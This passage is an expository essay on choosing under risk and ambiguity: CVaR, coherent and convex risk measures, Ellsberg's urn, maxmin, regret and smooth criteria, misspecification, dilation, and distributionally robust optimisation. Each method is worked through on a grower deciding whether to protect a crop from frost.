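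To choose an action by CVaR, one would seem to need the VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to find both at once, using the form

CVaR_τ(L) = min over v of { v + (1/τ) E[(L − v)₊] }

where (x)₊ is *x* if positive and 0 otherwise. Think of *v* as a reserve, with a penalty of 1/τ for each unit by which the loss exceeds it. Raising the reserve by one unit costs 1 and saves P(L > v)/τ, so it is worthwhile until the chance of exceeding the reserve has fallen to τ, which happens at the VaR. For the unprotected crop and a 10% tail, the expression in brackets equals 60 + 0.4v for reserves from 0 to 100. The best reserve is 0 and the minimum is 60. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat losses that take separate values, like the grower's 0 and 100. With a finite list of scenarios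 and costs that are linear in the decision, the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even at large scale.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have and called a measure with all four *coherent*. For losses, they are:

- *Monotonicity*: if one position loses at least as much as another in every state, its risk is at least as high.
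- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain loss of *m* raises the risk by *m*.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- *Subadditivity*: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last one. Take two independent loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of default and nothing recovered. At the 95% level, each has a VaR of 0, because it is repaid 96% of the time. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. A bank limited by VaR would do better to lend 200 to a single borrower with the same default risk, because the VaR would still be 0. CVaR at the same level is 80 for each loan of 100, 103 for the pair and 160 for the single loan of 200, so it is lower when the money is spread.

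Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point out that under this axiom an acceptable position remains acceptable at any multiple of its size. But a grower who can absorb one lost crop may not be able to absorb ten. Föllmer and Weber therefore concentrate on the wider class of *convex* risk measures, which reward diversification without requiring positive homogeneity.

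### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR also equals the highest average loss under any distribution Q that multiplies the probability of each state by at most 1/τ:

CVaR_τ(L) = max { E_Q[L] : dQ/dP ≤ 1/τ }

The first step of the proof is to show that no such Q gives an average loss above the CVaR. For any reserve *v*, the average of L under Q is at most v + E_Q[(L − v)₊], because replacing L − v by its positive part cannot lower the average. Q raises no state's probability by more than a factor of 1/τ, so this is at most v + (1/τ) E_P[(L − v)₊]. The smallest value of this bound over all *v* is the CVaR. The second step is to find a Q that reaches the CVaR. Let Q multiply the probability of the worst fraction τ of cases by 1/τ and give the rest zero, splitting a state if it straddles the boundary. The average loss under this Q is the average over the tail, which is the CVaR.

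With a 10% tail, the worst-case distribution can raise any probability at most tenfold. The probability of frost goes from 6% to 60%, and the average loss is 60. The grower acts like someone who minimises average cost and believes frost is 60% likely, even though the grower's own estimate is 6%. Subadditivity follows because the distribution that is worst for two loans together cannot be worse for either loan than that loan's own worst distribution. According to Föllmer and Weber, every coherent measure is a worst-case average over some set of distributions, given technical conditions. Here the tail fraction determines the set, whereas other methods build one from data.

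### Plans that do not survive the evening

A plan that minimises CVaR today may not minimise it tomorrow. Suppose the grower plans a day ahead, when there is a 10% chance that tomorrow evening will be clear. Frost has a 6% chance on a clear evening and cannot happen under cloud, so the worst 10% of days are the clear ones. The average loss over those days is 6 if the grower plans to leave the crop alone and 10 if they plan to protect it on clear evenings, so the better plan is to leave it alone. But once a clear evening arrives, leaving the crop alone gives an average loss of 60 over the worst tenth of such evenings, so the grower protects it after all, even though the plan already covered clear evenings. Minimising average cost would mean leaving the crop alone at both times.

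The grower could commit to the plan, for example by not renting heaters. The alternative is to build consistency into the measure. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* does this with an extra axiom that forbids judgements from contradicting each other over time. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) presents cases where risk can be calculated recursively, working back from the last period. For the grower, this means finding the CVaR for each kind of evening, then the CVaR of those figures. Leaving the crop alone counts as 60 on clear evenings, so it also counts as 60 the day before, and protecting it is the better choice at both times.

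Recursion removes the reversal but adds caution at every stage. In this example, a 10% tail applied twice is equivalent to looking at the worst 1% of days. A related problem arises over many nights. If the chance of frost is 6% on each of 200 independent nights, protecting every time costs 2,000. Leaving the crop alone costs 1,200 on average, and about 1,800 on average in the worst tenth of such runs. CVaR therefore favors protecting when applied to each night but not when applied to the total, and the formula doesn't determine which loss the grower should use.

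### Estimating and using the tail

In practice, CVaR has to be estimated from data. The standard estimate is the mean of the largest recorded losses, so 1,000 observations leave only 10 for the worst 1%. If one of those ten losses had been 1,000 larger, the estimate would have been 100 higher. Föllmer and Weber consider this sensitivity intended, since a measure of extreme losses should respond to their size, while VaR is stable largely because it does not depend on how large they are. CVaR is also harder to check against outcomes. No scoring rule like the Brier score makes it optimal to report one's true CVaR, although statisticians disagree about how much that matters for testing.

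The grower's case is easier because the costs are known and only the chance of frost is uncertain. The record of 12 frosts in 200 nights suggests a chance between 3% and 10%. Over that range the CVaR lies between 30 and 100, and protecting is always the better choice.

The Swiss Solvency Test uses CVaR to assess whether insurers hold enough capital. Researchers also use it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents that avoid disastrous runs as well as scoring well on average. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a classifier to minimise CVaR distorts its probabilities. In one example, the true probabilities of two classes are 80% and 20%, but the prediction that minimises CVaR is about 61% and 39%. A grower who used such a forecast with a cautious decision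 rule would be applying caution twice. When the costs of a decision are known, it is safer to train the model for accurate probabilities and apply caution only when choosing.

Löhr and colleagues also note that CVaR protects only against limited reweightings of the estimated distribution. Suppose the hillside weather station leads the model to give frost a 0.5% chance. CVaR with a 10% tail raises that to 5%, and the grower doesn't protect the crop, even if the true chance in the hollow is 15%. Their method also takes the worst case over a set of plausible distributions. In their tests on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

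## Guarding against the probabilities being wrong: ambiguity aversion

Under expected utility theory, a grower whose estimate of the chance of frost may be far off should average over the possible chances. Many economists and philosophers think people may reasonably be more cautious about an unknown probability than about a known one, even when the possible values of the unknown one average out to the known one. Economists call this attitude *ambiguity aversion*. The standard argument for it begins with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

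### Ellsberg's urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball, a player chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| III | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| IV | 0 | 10 | 10 |

People commonly choose I over II and IV over III. In both cases they pick the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third for I and two thirds for IV.

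No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Let R, B and Y be the player's probabilities for the three colours. A player who prefers the bet more likely to win chooses I over II only if R > B, and IV over III only if B + Y > R + Y, which reduces to B > R. These conditions contradict each other, whatever the prize is worth. Rank-dependent utility can explain the Allais choices but not these, because it still ranks bets with the same two payoffs by the chance of winning. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since III and IV are I and II, respectively, with an extra 10 on yellow.

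In a handbook chapter, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous. Laboratory results are more mixed when people face losses, as the grower does, and in some of these studies people preferred the ambiguous option.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler suggest judging whether a choice is reasonable by asking whether people regret it once someone has explained its consequences, without giving them new information. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people kept to the choices in his example after seeing that these conflicted with Savage's axioms.

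Defenders of such people argue that one number cannot show how little evidence lies behind it. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) illustrates this view before arguing against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that the proper response to such evidence is to have no precise probability at all. A set of probabilities then replaces the single number. For the urn, the set contains every value of B from 0 to 2/3. For the grower, suppose the model forecasts a 6% chance, but doubts about the hillside station mean the chance could be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

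### The worst case and the largest regret

Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule is to choose the action whose largest expected loss is smallest. If the grower considers every probability of frost from 0 to 1 possible, the worst case for an unprotected crop is certain frost and a loss of 100. The grower would therefore protect the crop even if heating cost 99.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility* (1989) applies the same caution within an ambiguity set C:

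V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here f is an action and E_P is the average under the distribution P. In the urn, bet I is worth 3.3, II is worth 0, III is worth 3.3 and IV is worth 6.7, so the rule prefers I to II and IV to III, matching Ellsberg's choices. On the frosty evening, leaving the crop alone has a worst-case average cost of 14 and protecting it costs 10, so the grower protects it. Only the upper end of the range of frost probabilities affects this decision. CVaR is a special case in which the tail fraction determines the set of distributions.

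Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms, as Savage did for expected utility. They require independence only for mixtures with sure outcomes, and add that a mixture of two equally good actions must be at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally ambiguous, but a mixture of half of each pays 5 if the ball is black or yellow, and there are known to be 60 such balls.

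Savage's *minimax regret* also counts the cost of needless caution. An action's regret is how much more it is expected to cost than the best action for the true probability. At a 3% chance of frost, protecting the crop costs 10 and leaving it has an expected cost of 3, so protecting has a regret of 7. At 14%, leaving it has an expected cost of 14 and protecting still costs 10, so leaving it has a regret of 4. The rule picks the action with the smaller maximum regret, so this grower does not protect the crop.

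Under minimax regret, adding an option that the grower doesn't choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose the grower could also protect the crop and buy, for 10, a bet that pays 120 if frost comes. Protecting and betting together would cost 16.4 on average at a 3% chance of frost and 3.2 at 14%. With this option available, the largest regret from leaving the crop alone rises to 10.8, while that from protecting alone stays at 7. The new option itself has a regret of 13.4 at 3%, so the grower switches to protecting without the bet.

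### Averaging and penalties

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *smooth model* (2005) keeps a probability μ(q) for each candidate model q, as a Bayesian would, but applies a curved function φ to each model's expected utility before averaging:

V(f) = Σ_q μ(q) · φ(E_q[u(f)])

Suppose the grower considers frost chances of 3% and 14% equally likely. The average is 8.5%, so an expected utility maximiser leaves the crop unprotected. If φ penalises the square of each expected loss, the average penalty is (3² + 14²)/2 = 102.5 for leaving the crop unprotected and 10² = 100 for protecting it, so the grower protects it. When φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and as φ becomes more curved, the rule approaches maxmin.

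Maxmin has an abrupt boundary. A 14% chance of frost counts as fully as 6%, and 14.1% does not count at all. *Variational* preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the boundary with a cost c(p) for each distribution:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

Maxmin is the case where the cost is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted their *multiplier criterion* from control engineering. Its cost is λR(p‖q), where q is the forecast, R(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, and λ sets how heavily departures from the forecast are penalized. A lower λ means the decision-maker is more afraid that the model is wrong.

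An imaginary opponent can raise the chance of frost above 6% to hurt the grower, but incurs the penalty for doing so. The opponent does best by multiplying the odds of frost by e^(100/λ). At λ = 100, this raises the chance to 14.8%. The expected loss is then 14.8, and subtracting the penalty of 5.0 gives an adjusted loss of 9.8. At λ = 50, the chance becomes 32% and the adjusted loss is 16.2. The grower leaves the crop unprotected at λ = 100 and protects it at λ = 50, with the switch at a λ of about 96.

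Putting the opponent's best choice back into the criterion gives a closed form with no minimisation left to do:

V(f) = −λ ln E_q[e^(−u(f)/λ)]

For the unprotected crop, the adjusted loss is λ ln(0.94 + 0.06e^(100/λ)). The multiplier criterion ranks actions the same way as expected utility with the curved utility −e^(−u/λ), so the grower's choices look the same as those of a risk-averse person who fully trusts the 6%. The criterion therefore cannot produce Ellsberg's choices when a single q covers all three colours.

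### When every model is suspect

Maxmin guards against choosing the wrong model from a set, and the multiplier criterion guards against errors in one model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper on misspecification, combine the two concerns. Their decision-maker has a set Q of *structured* models, which have some scientific or practical motivation, such as rival climate models. The decision-maker suspects that all of them are wrong, and so also considers *unstructured* models, which are any other distributions. These have no motivation of their own and serve only to test how much an error could hurt. The criterion is

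V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

The penalty on a model p is zero if p is one of the structured models in Q, and it grows with p's distance from the nearest one. If that distance c is λR(p‖q), where R is relative entropy, the value of an act is the lowest of its multiplier values over the models q in Q.

Suppose hillside records from several stations put the chance of frost between 3% and 8%. Maxmin gives a worst-case loss of 8, so the grower leaves the crop unprotected. With λ = 100, the new criterion gives an adjusted loss of 12.9, so the grower protects it. That figure comes from a distribution with a 19% chance of frost, which is outside the range but near enough to the 8% model to matter.

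More data can resolve ambiguity between models without removing the fear that all of them are misspecified. Data from more hillside nights might narrow the range to 6% alone, and maxmin would then be the same as expected utility. The grower who suspects that all the hillside models are wrong would still count an unprotected night as a loss of 9.8 instead of 6. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe maxmin as the rule of someone who is averse to ambiguity but neutral towards misspecification.

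Their axioms use two rankings of actions, one for what a person can conclude and one for what the person chooses. The first puts an action above another only if it does better starting from every structured model, so it leaves some pairs unranked. The second must cover every pair. An axiom of caution connects them by requiring the person to take a sure action over an uncertain one unless the first ranking puts the uncertain one at least level with it. This axiom leads to judging actions by their worst case over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give a more general criterion without the caution axiom, which allows Bayesian weights on the structured models.

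The table compares the rules on the same evening, with protection costing 10.

| Rule | Chance of frost considered | Unprotected crop counts as a loss of | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6% | 6 | leave |
| Minimax | any | 100 | protect |
| Minimax regret | 3% to 14% | regret of 4, against 7 for protecting | leave |
| Maxmin | 3% to 14% | 14 | protect |
| Smooth, squared losses | 3% or 14%, equally likely | 10.1 | protect |
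| Multiplier, λ = 100 | near 6% | 9.8 | leave |
| Multiplier, λ = 50 | near 6% | 16.2 | protect |
| Maxmin | 3% to 8% | 8 | leave |
| Misspecification, λ = 100 | near 3% to 8% | 12.9 | protect |

### Arbitrary sets and refused bets

One objection, illustrated by the table, is that the decision depends on a range or a penalty that the evidence does not determine. A maxmin grower leaves the crop alone if the range stops at 9% and protects it if the range stops at 11%. The ends of the range are as exact as the single number it replaced. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, note that people who knew precisely how a model was wrong would repair it, but that allowing for too many kinds of error may leave little of value to say about the decision. Using statistical methods to choose the set of probabilities from data makes the choice less arbitrary.

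Elga's own objection concerns bets offered one after the other. Suppose the grower's range for frost is 10% to 80%. Bet A loses 10 if frost comes and wins 15 if it does not. Bet B wins 15 if frost comes and loses 10 if it does not. The grower knows both offers are coming and will learn nothing in between. The worst expected value is −5 for A and −7.5 for B, so a maxmin grower who judges each bet separately refuses both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

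Elga argues that every rule for imprecise probabilities that avoids this problem has some other unacceptable consequence. The grower could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then the imprecision would not affect any of their decisions. The grower could plan to take B after refusing A, but for someone who cares only about money, the choice about B is the same whether or not they were offered A.

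Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin in particular. The arithmetic supports them in this case. A grower who already holds A will take B, because the pair gives a certain 5 while A alone has a worst case of −5. Foreseeing this, the grower takes A, so only someone who considers each bet in isolation is in danger of refusing both.

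### Evidence that widens belief

A more serious problem is that new information can turn an exact probability into a wide range. Suppose long records from the hollow itself have settled the chance of frost at exactly 6%. A neighbour then installs a sensor whose light comes on during half of all evenings, but nobody knows how the light relates to frost. The chance of both light and frost could be anything from 0% to 6%, so dividing by one half puts the chance of frost on a lit evening between 0% and 12%. The same calculation gives the same range for a dark evening, so the exact 6% becomes a range whether or not the light comes on. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call this dilation.

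Before looking, the grower's best plan is to leave the crop alone whatever the light shows, because that costs 6 on average under every distribution in the set. After looking, leaving the crop alone has a worst-case average cost of 12, so the grower protects it. This happens whether the light is on or off, so the grower pays 10 for protection every night. A grower who foresees this reversal would pay up to 4 a night to have the light covered, and would then never learn what it means. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation is hard to rule out. Anyone who demands immunity to it and accepts that fair coins exist has to give up imprecise probabilities.

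*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008; revised version published 2009) uses such reversals to argue against ambiguity aversion in general. In the urn example, suppose a player can have bet III for free. For a fee of 1, the player can instead have a ticket that pays 10 on yellow and, if the ball is not yellow, lets the player bet on red or black for the same prize. The player buys the ticket, planning to bet on black, because that amounts to bet IV. On hearing that the ball is not yellow, the player updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3, so the player bets on red. The result is bet III minus the fee.

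Some theorists prevent the reversal by discarding the distributions that would upset the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that choices then depend on money already spent. In their example, a player can pay a fee to add a prize of 10 on yellow. If the fee is 3, the player pays, then bets on the ambiguous colour after learning that the ball is not yellow. If the fee is 4, the player declines, then bets on the colour with the known count after the same news, even though the remaining bets are the same in both cases.

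Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more than the person taking it, or can influence the odds, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is sensible. People may carry this habit into laboratories, where nobody is manipulating the urn. If so, Ellsberg's choices are weaker evidence that ambiguity aversion is reasonable. The explanation also suggests less caution for the grower, since no opponent controls the weather. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories do not make Ellsberg's choices rational, but argues that rational choice under ambiguity should still aim at robustness.

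### What the defenders give up

Siniscalchi's reply, *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), accepts the examples but denies that they are a problem for ambiguity aversion. A theory of choice over time can have any two of three features: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, plans that people still want to carry out later, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. It can't have all three, because the last two together imply the sure-thing principle, which unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity allow people to violate. Siniscalchi keeps the first and the last, and assumes that people foresee when they will change their minds and plan around it.

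On this account, the grower covers the light to avoid choosing with updated preferences, not to avoid the news itself. Looking would do no harm if the grower could commit to a plan in advance. The same is true of any information, because a person who can commit to a plan can commit to ignoring what they learn.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the point about commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is resisting a physical urge, while an ambiguity-averse person is guarding against a model they made and could change. Siniscalchi replies that the theory describes people who have reflected and kept their preferences, so any remaining objection expresses the critic's taste. This answers the charge of incoherence but gives the grower little reason to adopt the rule, because without a way to commit, the light raises the average cost from 6 to 10 under every distribution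 the grower considers possible.

Epstein and Schneider (*Recursive Multiple-Priors*, 2002) keep plans stable by restricting the set instead. They proved that, given their other axioms, maxmin choices are consistent over time exactly when the set is *rectangular* and the decision-maker updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set contains every distribution made by combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any members' probabilities for what follows it.

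In the light example, the smallest rectangular set allows the chance of frost to be 12% on both lit and dark evenings. Before the grower looks at the light, the overall chance therefore ranges from 0% to 12%. The grower protects from the start and never reverses that decision, but the set no longer reflects the knowledge that the overall chance is 6%. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the same difficulty in Ellsberg's urn. If the chance of black is between 1/6 and 1/2 and the player will be told whether the ball is yellow, the smallest rectangular set puts the chance of red anywhere from 20% to 56%, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The player then prefers bet III to bet IV, contrary to Ellsberg's prediction.

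They conclude that consistency over time is natural in settings where people think about uncertainty one step at a time, but problematic in some others. A grower who each evening puts the chance of frost that night between 3% and 14%, whatever happened on earlier nights, already has a rectangular set for the season. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not leave out the awkward cases, because they are not unusual. The neighbour's light is one such case, because it appears partway through an evening and gives information about a frost whose overall chance the grower already knows.

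## Building the set of plausible distributions from data: robust optimisation and its price

The rules for ambiguity need a set of probabilities, and the grower's range of 3% to 14% was only an assumption. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) calculates the set from records instead. Its usual justification, which differs from Ellsberg's, is that a plan's cost estimated from a limited record is often too low, and a decision-maker may want an estimate that rarely is.

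### Disappointment

Suppose the true chance of frost is 6%, so an unprotected crop costs 6 a night on average. The grower doesn't know this and estimates the cost from 100 similar nights. The estimate will be too low if fewer than six of those nights froze, which has a 44% chance of happening.

*Out-of-sample disappointment* is the probability that an action's true average cost exceeds the estimate. Simeone shows that for a fixed action it approaches one half as the record grows, because the errors of an average become symmetrical. More data make the errors smaller but no less frequent. Disappointment is more likely when we choose the action with the lowest estimated cost, since an action is more likely to be chosen when the record understates its cost.

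### From the record to a decision

DRO has four steps:

1. Count how often each outcome occurred. These shares form the *empirical distribution*, here 6% frost and 94% no frost.
2. Choose a distance between distributions and a radius *r*. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within *r* of the empirical one.
3. For each action, find the distribution in the set that makes its average cost highest.
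4. Choose the action for which this worst-case cost is lowest.

The last two steps are maxmin expected utility. The simplest distance is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the two chances of frost, so a radius of 0.05 allows any chance from 1% to 11%. For *k* possible outcomes and *n* independent observations, Simeone gives the radius

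r = √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With this radius, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true distribution is one of those in step 3, so the worst-case cost of every action is at least its true average cost. Disappointment, where the true average cost exceeds the worst-case cost, can therefore happen only if the set misses the true distribution, which has probability at most δ. The argument covers every action at once, so it also holds for the one the grower chooses.

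For two outcomes and δ = 0.05, the radius is √(4.38/(2n)). The table applies it to three records with the same frequency of frost. The last two columns use a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Record | Highest chance of frost, total variation | Decision | Highest chance of frost, Kullback–Leibler | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 frosts in 100 nights | 20.8% | protect | 13.6% | protect |
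| 60 in 1,000 | 10.7% | protect | 8.0% | leave |
| 600 in 10,000 | 7.5% | leave | 6.6% | leave |

With total variation, the grower stops protecting after about 1,370 nights. At 50 comparable nights a year, that would take 27 years.

The guarantee covers only error from having limited data, so a set built from hillside records could still exclude the true chance of frost in the hollow. Cold spells also cause a problem, because neighbouring nights are not independent and 100 of them carry less information than the formula assumes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) develops a version for data in which each observation depends on the one before.

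### Which distance

The Kullback–Leibler columns follow from a result by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*. They looked for the method that adds least to the estimated cost while keeping disappointment rare. They required the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rn) as the record grows, whatever the true distribution. Any continuous way of estimating costs from observed frequencies was allowed, robust or not. For problems with finitely many outcomes, they proved that there is a unique best method, which is to take the worst case over all distributions *q* with

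R(p̂ ‖ q) ≤ r

where p̂ is the empirical distribution and R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reason is that if *q* were true, the chance of a record like p̂ would be roughly e^(−nR(p̂‖q)). The set therefore leaves out only distributions that would very rarely have produced such a record.

For 100 nights, setting e^(−rn) to 5% gives a radius of 0.030. The highest chance of frost in the set is then 13.6%, and the grower could stop protecting after about 290 nights instead of 1,370. In large samples, no method does better by this standard. With only two outcomes, the 5% limit on disappointment holds for records of any length.

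The Kullback–Leibler set can be smaller partly because it does not have to contain the truth 95% of the time. If the true chance of frost is below the set, the grower is still not disappointed, because leaving the crop alone costs less than estimated. The total-variation formula also does not reflect that a frequency near 6% varies less from record to record than one near 50%.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. After 100 nights without frost, the set above allows a frost probability of up to 3%. With the order reversed, as in much earlier work, the set would contain only distributions in which frost is impossible, because giving any probability to an outcome missing from the record makes the reversed divergence infinite.

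No two evenings are identical, so it is often unclear how many nights count as similar. Löhr and colleagues give each training case a weight between 0 and 1 according to how closely it resembles the new case in a neural network's internal representation. The sum of the weights replaces *n*. With a 5% cut-off and weights that sum to 100, their radius is also 0.030, and it is larger for an evening unlike those in the training data. The sum isn't a count of independent observations, so the 5% limit on disappointment does not automatically apply.

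Unlike those two distances, the *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how close outcomes are to each other. It is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement is probability multiplied by the distance it travels. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes the usual set of plausible distributions as a ball of a chosen radius around the observed data.

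Suppose the grower records the lowest temperature on each of 100 nights and counts 0°C or below as frost. Six nights had frost, and ten others had lows averaging 0.5°C. A radius of 0.05°C allows the 100 lows to move by 5 degrees in total, just enough to bring all ten down to 0°C, so the worst-case chance of frost is 16%. If every frost-free night had stayed at 5°C or above, the same radius would allow at most one more frost, and the worst case would be 7%. Total variation and Kullback–Leibler sets built only from the count of frosts would be the same for both records.

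### Robustness as a penalty

For a small radius, the worst case over a Kullback–Leibler set is approximately

average cost + √(2r) × standard deviation of the cost

Van Parys and colleagues derive this dependence on √r and the standard deviation. The cost of an unprotected crop has a standard deviation of 23.7, so after 100 nights the formula gives 6 + 0.245 × 23.7, or 11.8, compared with an exact value of 13.6. After 10,000 nights, the formula and the exact calculation both give 6.6.

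DRO therefore behaves much like *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to a model's training objective so that it does not fit the noise in a small sample. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) reviews work linking divergence sets to penalties on variance. In the logistic regression for frost, the temperature has a weight of 0.5, so a change of 1°C moves the score by 0.5 and the training loss by at most 0.5. If a Wasserstein set lets the recorded temperatures move, larger weights raise the worst-case loss, so training against it penalises large weights. Many practitioners use such a penalty without calling it robust optimisation.

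### What the caution costs

The *price of robustness* is the extra cost of a robust plan compared with the plan that would be best if the estimates were right. For the grower, we can calculate it by averaging over all possible records of 100 nights. With total variation, the radius for 100 nights is 14.8 points, so the robust grower protects even if the record shows no frost, and pays 10 a night. A grower who plugs in the observed frost frequency protects only if more than ten of the nights froze.

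| True chance of frost | Plug-in cost per night | Robust cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6.2 | 10 |
| 14% | 10.6 | 10 |

The robust rule loses nearly 4 a night in the first case and gains 0.6 in the second. The guarantee that its cost will rarely exceed the estimate holds, but the cost can still be high.

Theory also suggests that the plug-in rule is hard to beat on average loss. Yang and Yuan study decisions based on the average of past observations. In smooth problems, where a small change in the estimates leads to a small change in the best decision, they find that the plug-in rule's expected loss from imperfect information shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When the data also follow a bell curve, they find that no other rule improves on the leading term of this loss. They discuss a 2026 proof by Lam that, under suitable smoothness conditions, alternatives to the plug-in rule do no better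 to first order.

The exception Yang and Yuan identify involves rare extreme observations in problems where faster learning is possible. In one example, ten times as much data cuts worst-case loss by a factor of 10 under the plug-in rule, but by a factor of 100 if extreme values are truncated before averaging. Truncation stops a few observations from dominating the average, and it does not involve optimising against a worst-case distribution.

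Experiments most often favour DRO when samples are small. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025), a study of retail ordering with 50 trials for each sample size, a robust model based on the mean absolute deviation of demand earned the highest profit on later data when samples were small. In *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025), a regularised form of DRO had lower later costs and less tail risk than the plug-in rule over 200 repetitions with 50 observations each. In every repetition, however, the researchers chose the penalty that gave the lowest later cost. A real planner could not know that penalty in advance and may not do as well.

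*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) tests a related method that guards against a set of plausible outcomes rather than a set of plausible distributions. In a simulated problem of choosing items within a budget, the best robust plan was worth 0.03% to 0.14% less than the plug-in plan on data like the training data. When the researchers cut the value of items that had looked best, the robust plan was worth 1.2% to 1.35% more. The cuts were largest for the items with the most uncertain forecasts, so this test favoured the robust plan.

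The same study used demand records from the online grocer Dingdong Maicai to plan a week's stock for 500 combinations of product and store. The best robust plans cost between 7.7% and 9% less than the plug-in plan. But Zhao and colleagues had multiplied each day's actual demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised it by 10% on average. Part of the saving may therefore come from a shift that the forecasts could not have predicted.

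How the set was built mattered more than whether one was used. At the highest level of protection, a set based on the overall spread of past demand, without the forecast, produced plans that cost about 26% more than the plug-in plan. In the budget problem, a set of this kind led to buying nothing. The grower would make the same mistake by building one set from every night of the year and using it on both clear and overcast evenings.

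Robustness was also expensive in *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), a study of a Californian public body that buys electricity for local residents. Its planners must decide how much solar, wind and battery capacity to build without knowing future market prices. The researchers made robust plans by assuming that a chosen share of the uncertain prices would turn out badly, then calculated what each plan would cost on up to 157 price paths, 150 of them simulated.

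| Share of prices assumed to turn out badly | Planned cost | Average cost | Average over the worst 5% of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.2bn | $4.9bn | $5.3bn |
| 8% | $5.5bn | $5.3bn | $5.6bn |
| 40% | $5.8bn | $5.6bn | $5.8bn |

The robust plans cost more on average and also in the bad cases. They included less solar capacity, which saved on construction but lost more revenue from selling surplus power. The study counts the 8% plan as a success because it halved the gap between the worst cases and the planned cost, from 1.3% to 0.6%, but the gap narrowed only because the planned cost rose. A smaller gap matters to an organisation that must keep to a budget, but someone who wanted the lowest bills, even in bad years, would choose the plan with no protection.

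A robust plan sacrifices little performance when a nearly equivalent alternative exists. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, illustrates this with a supply network that has a bottleneck. If several routes are of similar length, spreading deliveries across them adds little time. If the only other route is a long detour, avoiding the bottleneck adds much more. The tutorial recommends always calculating how much performance a robust plan would sacrifice before adopting it.

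Robust planning can also conflict with the aim of treating identical cases alike because, as Simeone points out, the best robust policy may be random. Suppose frost is certain tonight, heaters fail if it is windy, and covers fail if it is not. The chance of wind is between 20% and 80%, and a failure means a loss of 100. Either method alone has a worst-case average loss of 80, but choosing between them by coin toss has an average loss of 50 whatever the chance of wind.

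### Choosing the size of the set

The 95% in the frost example is a convention. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, propose choosing the size of the set by comparing miscoverage with regret. *Miscoverage* is the chance that the actual outcome falls outside the set, and *regret* here means the extra cost compared with knowing the outcome in advance. Larger sets reduce miscoverage but usually increase regret.

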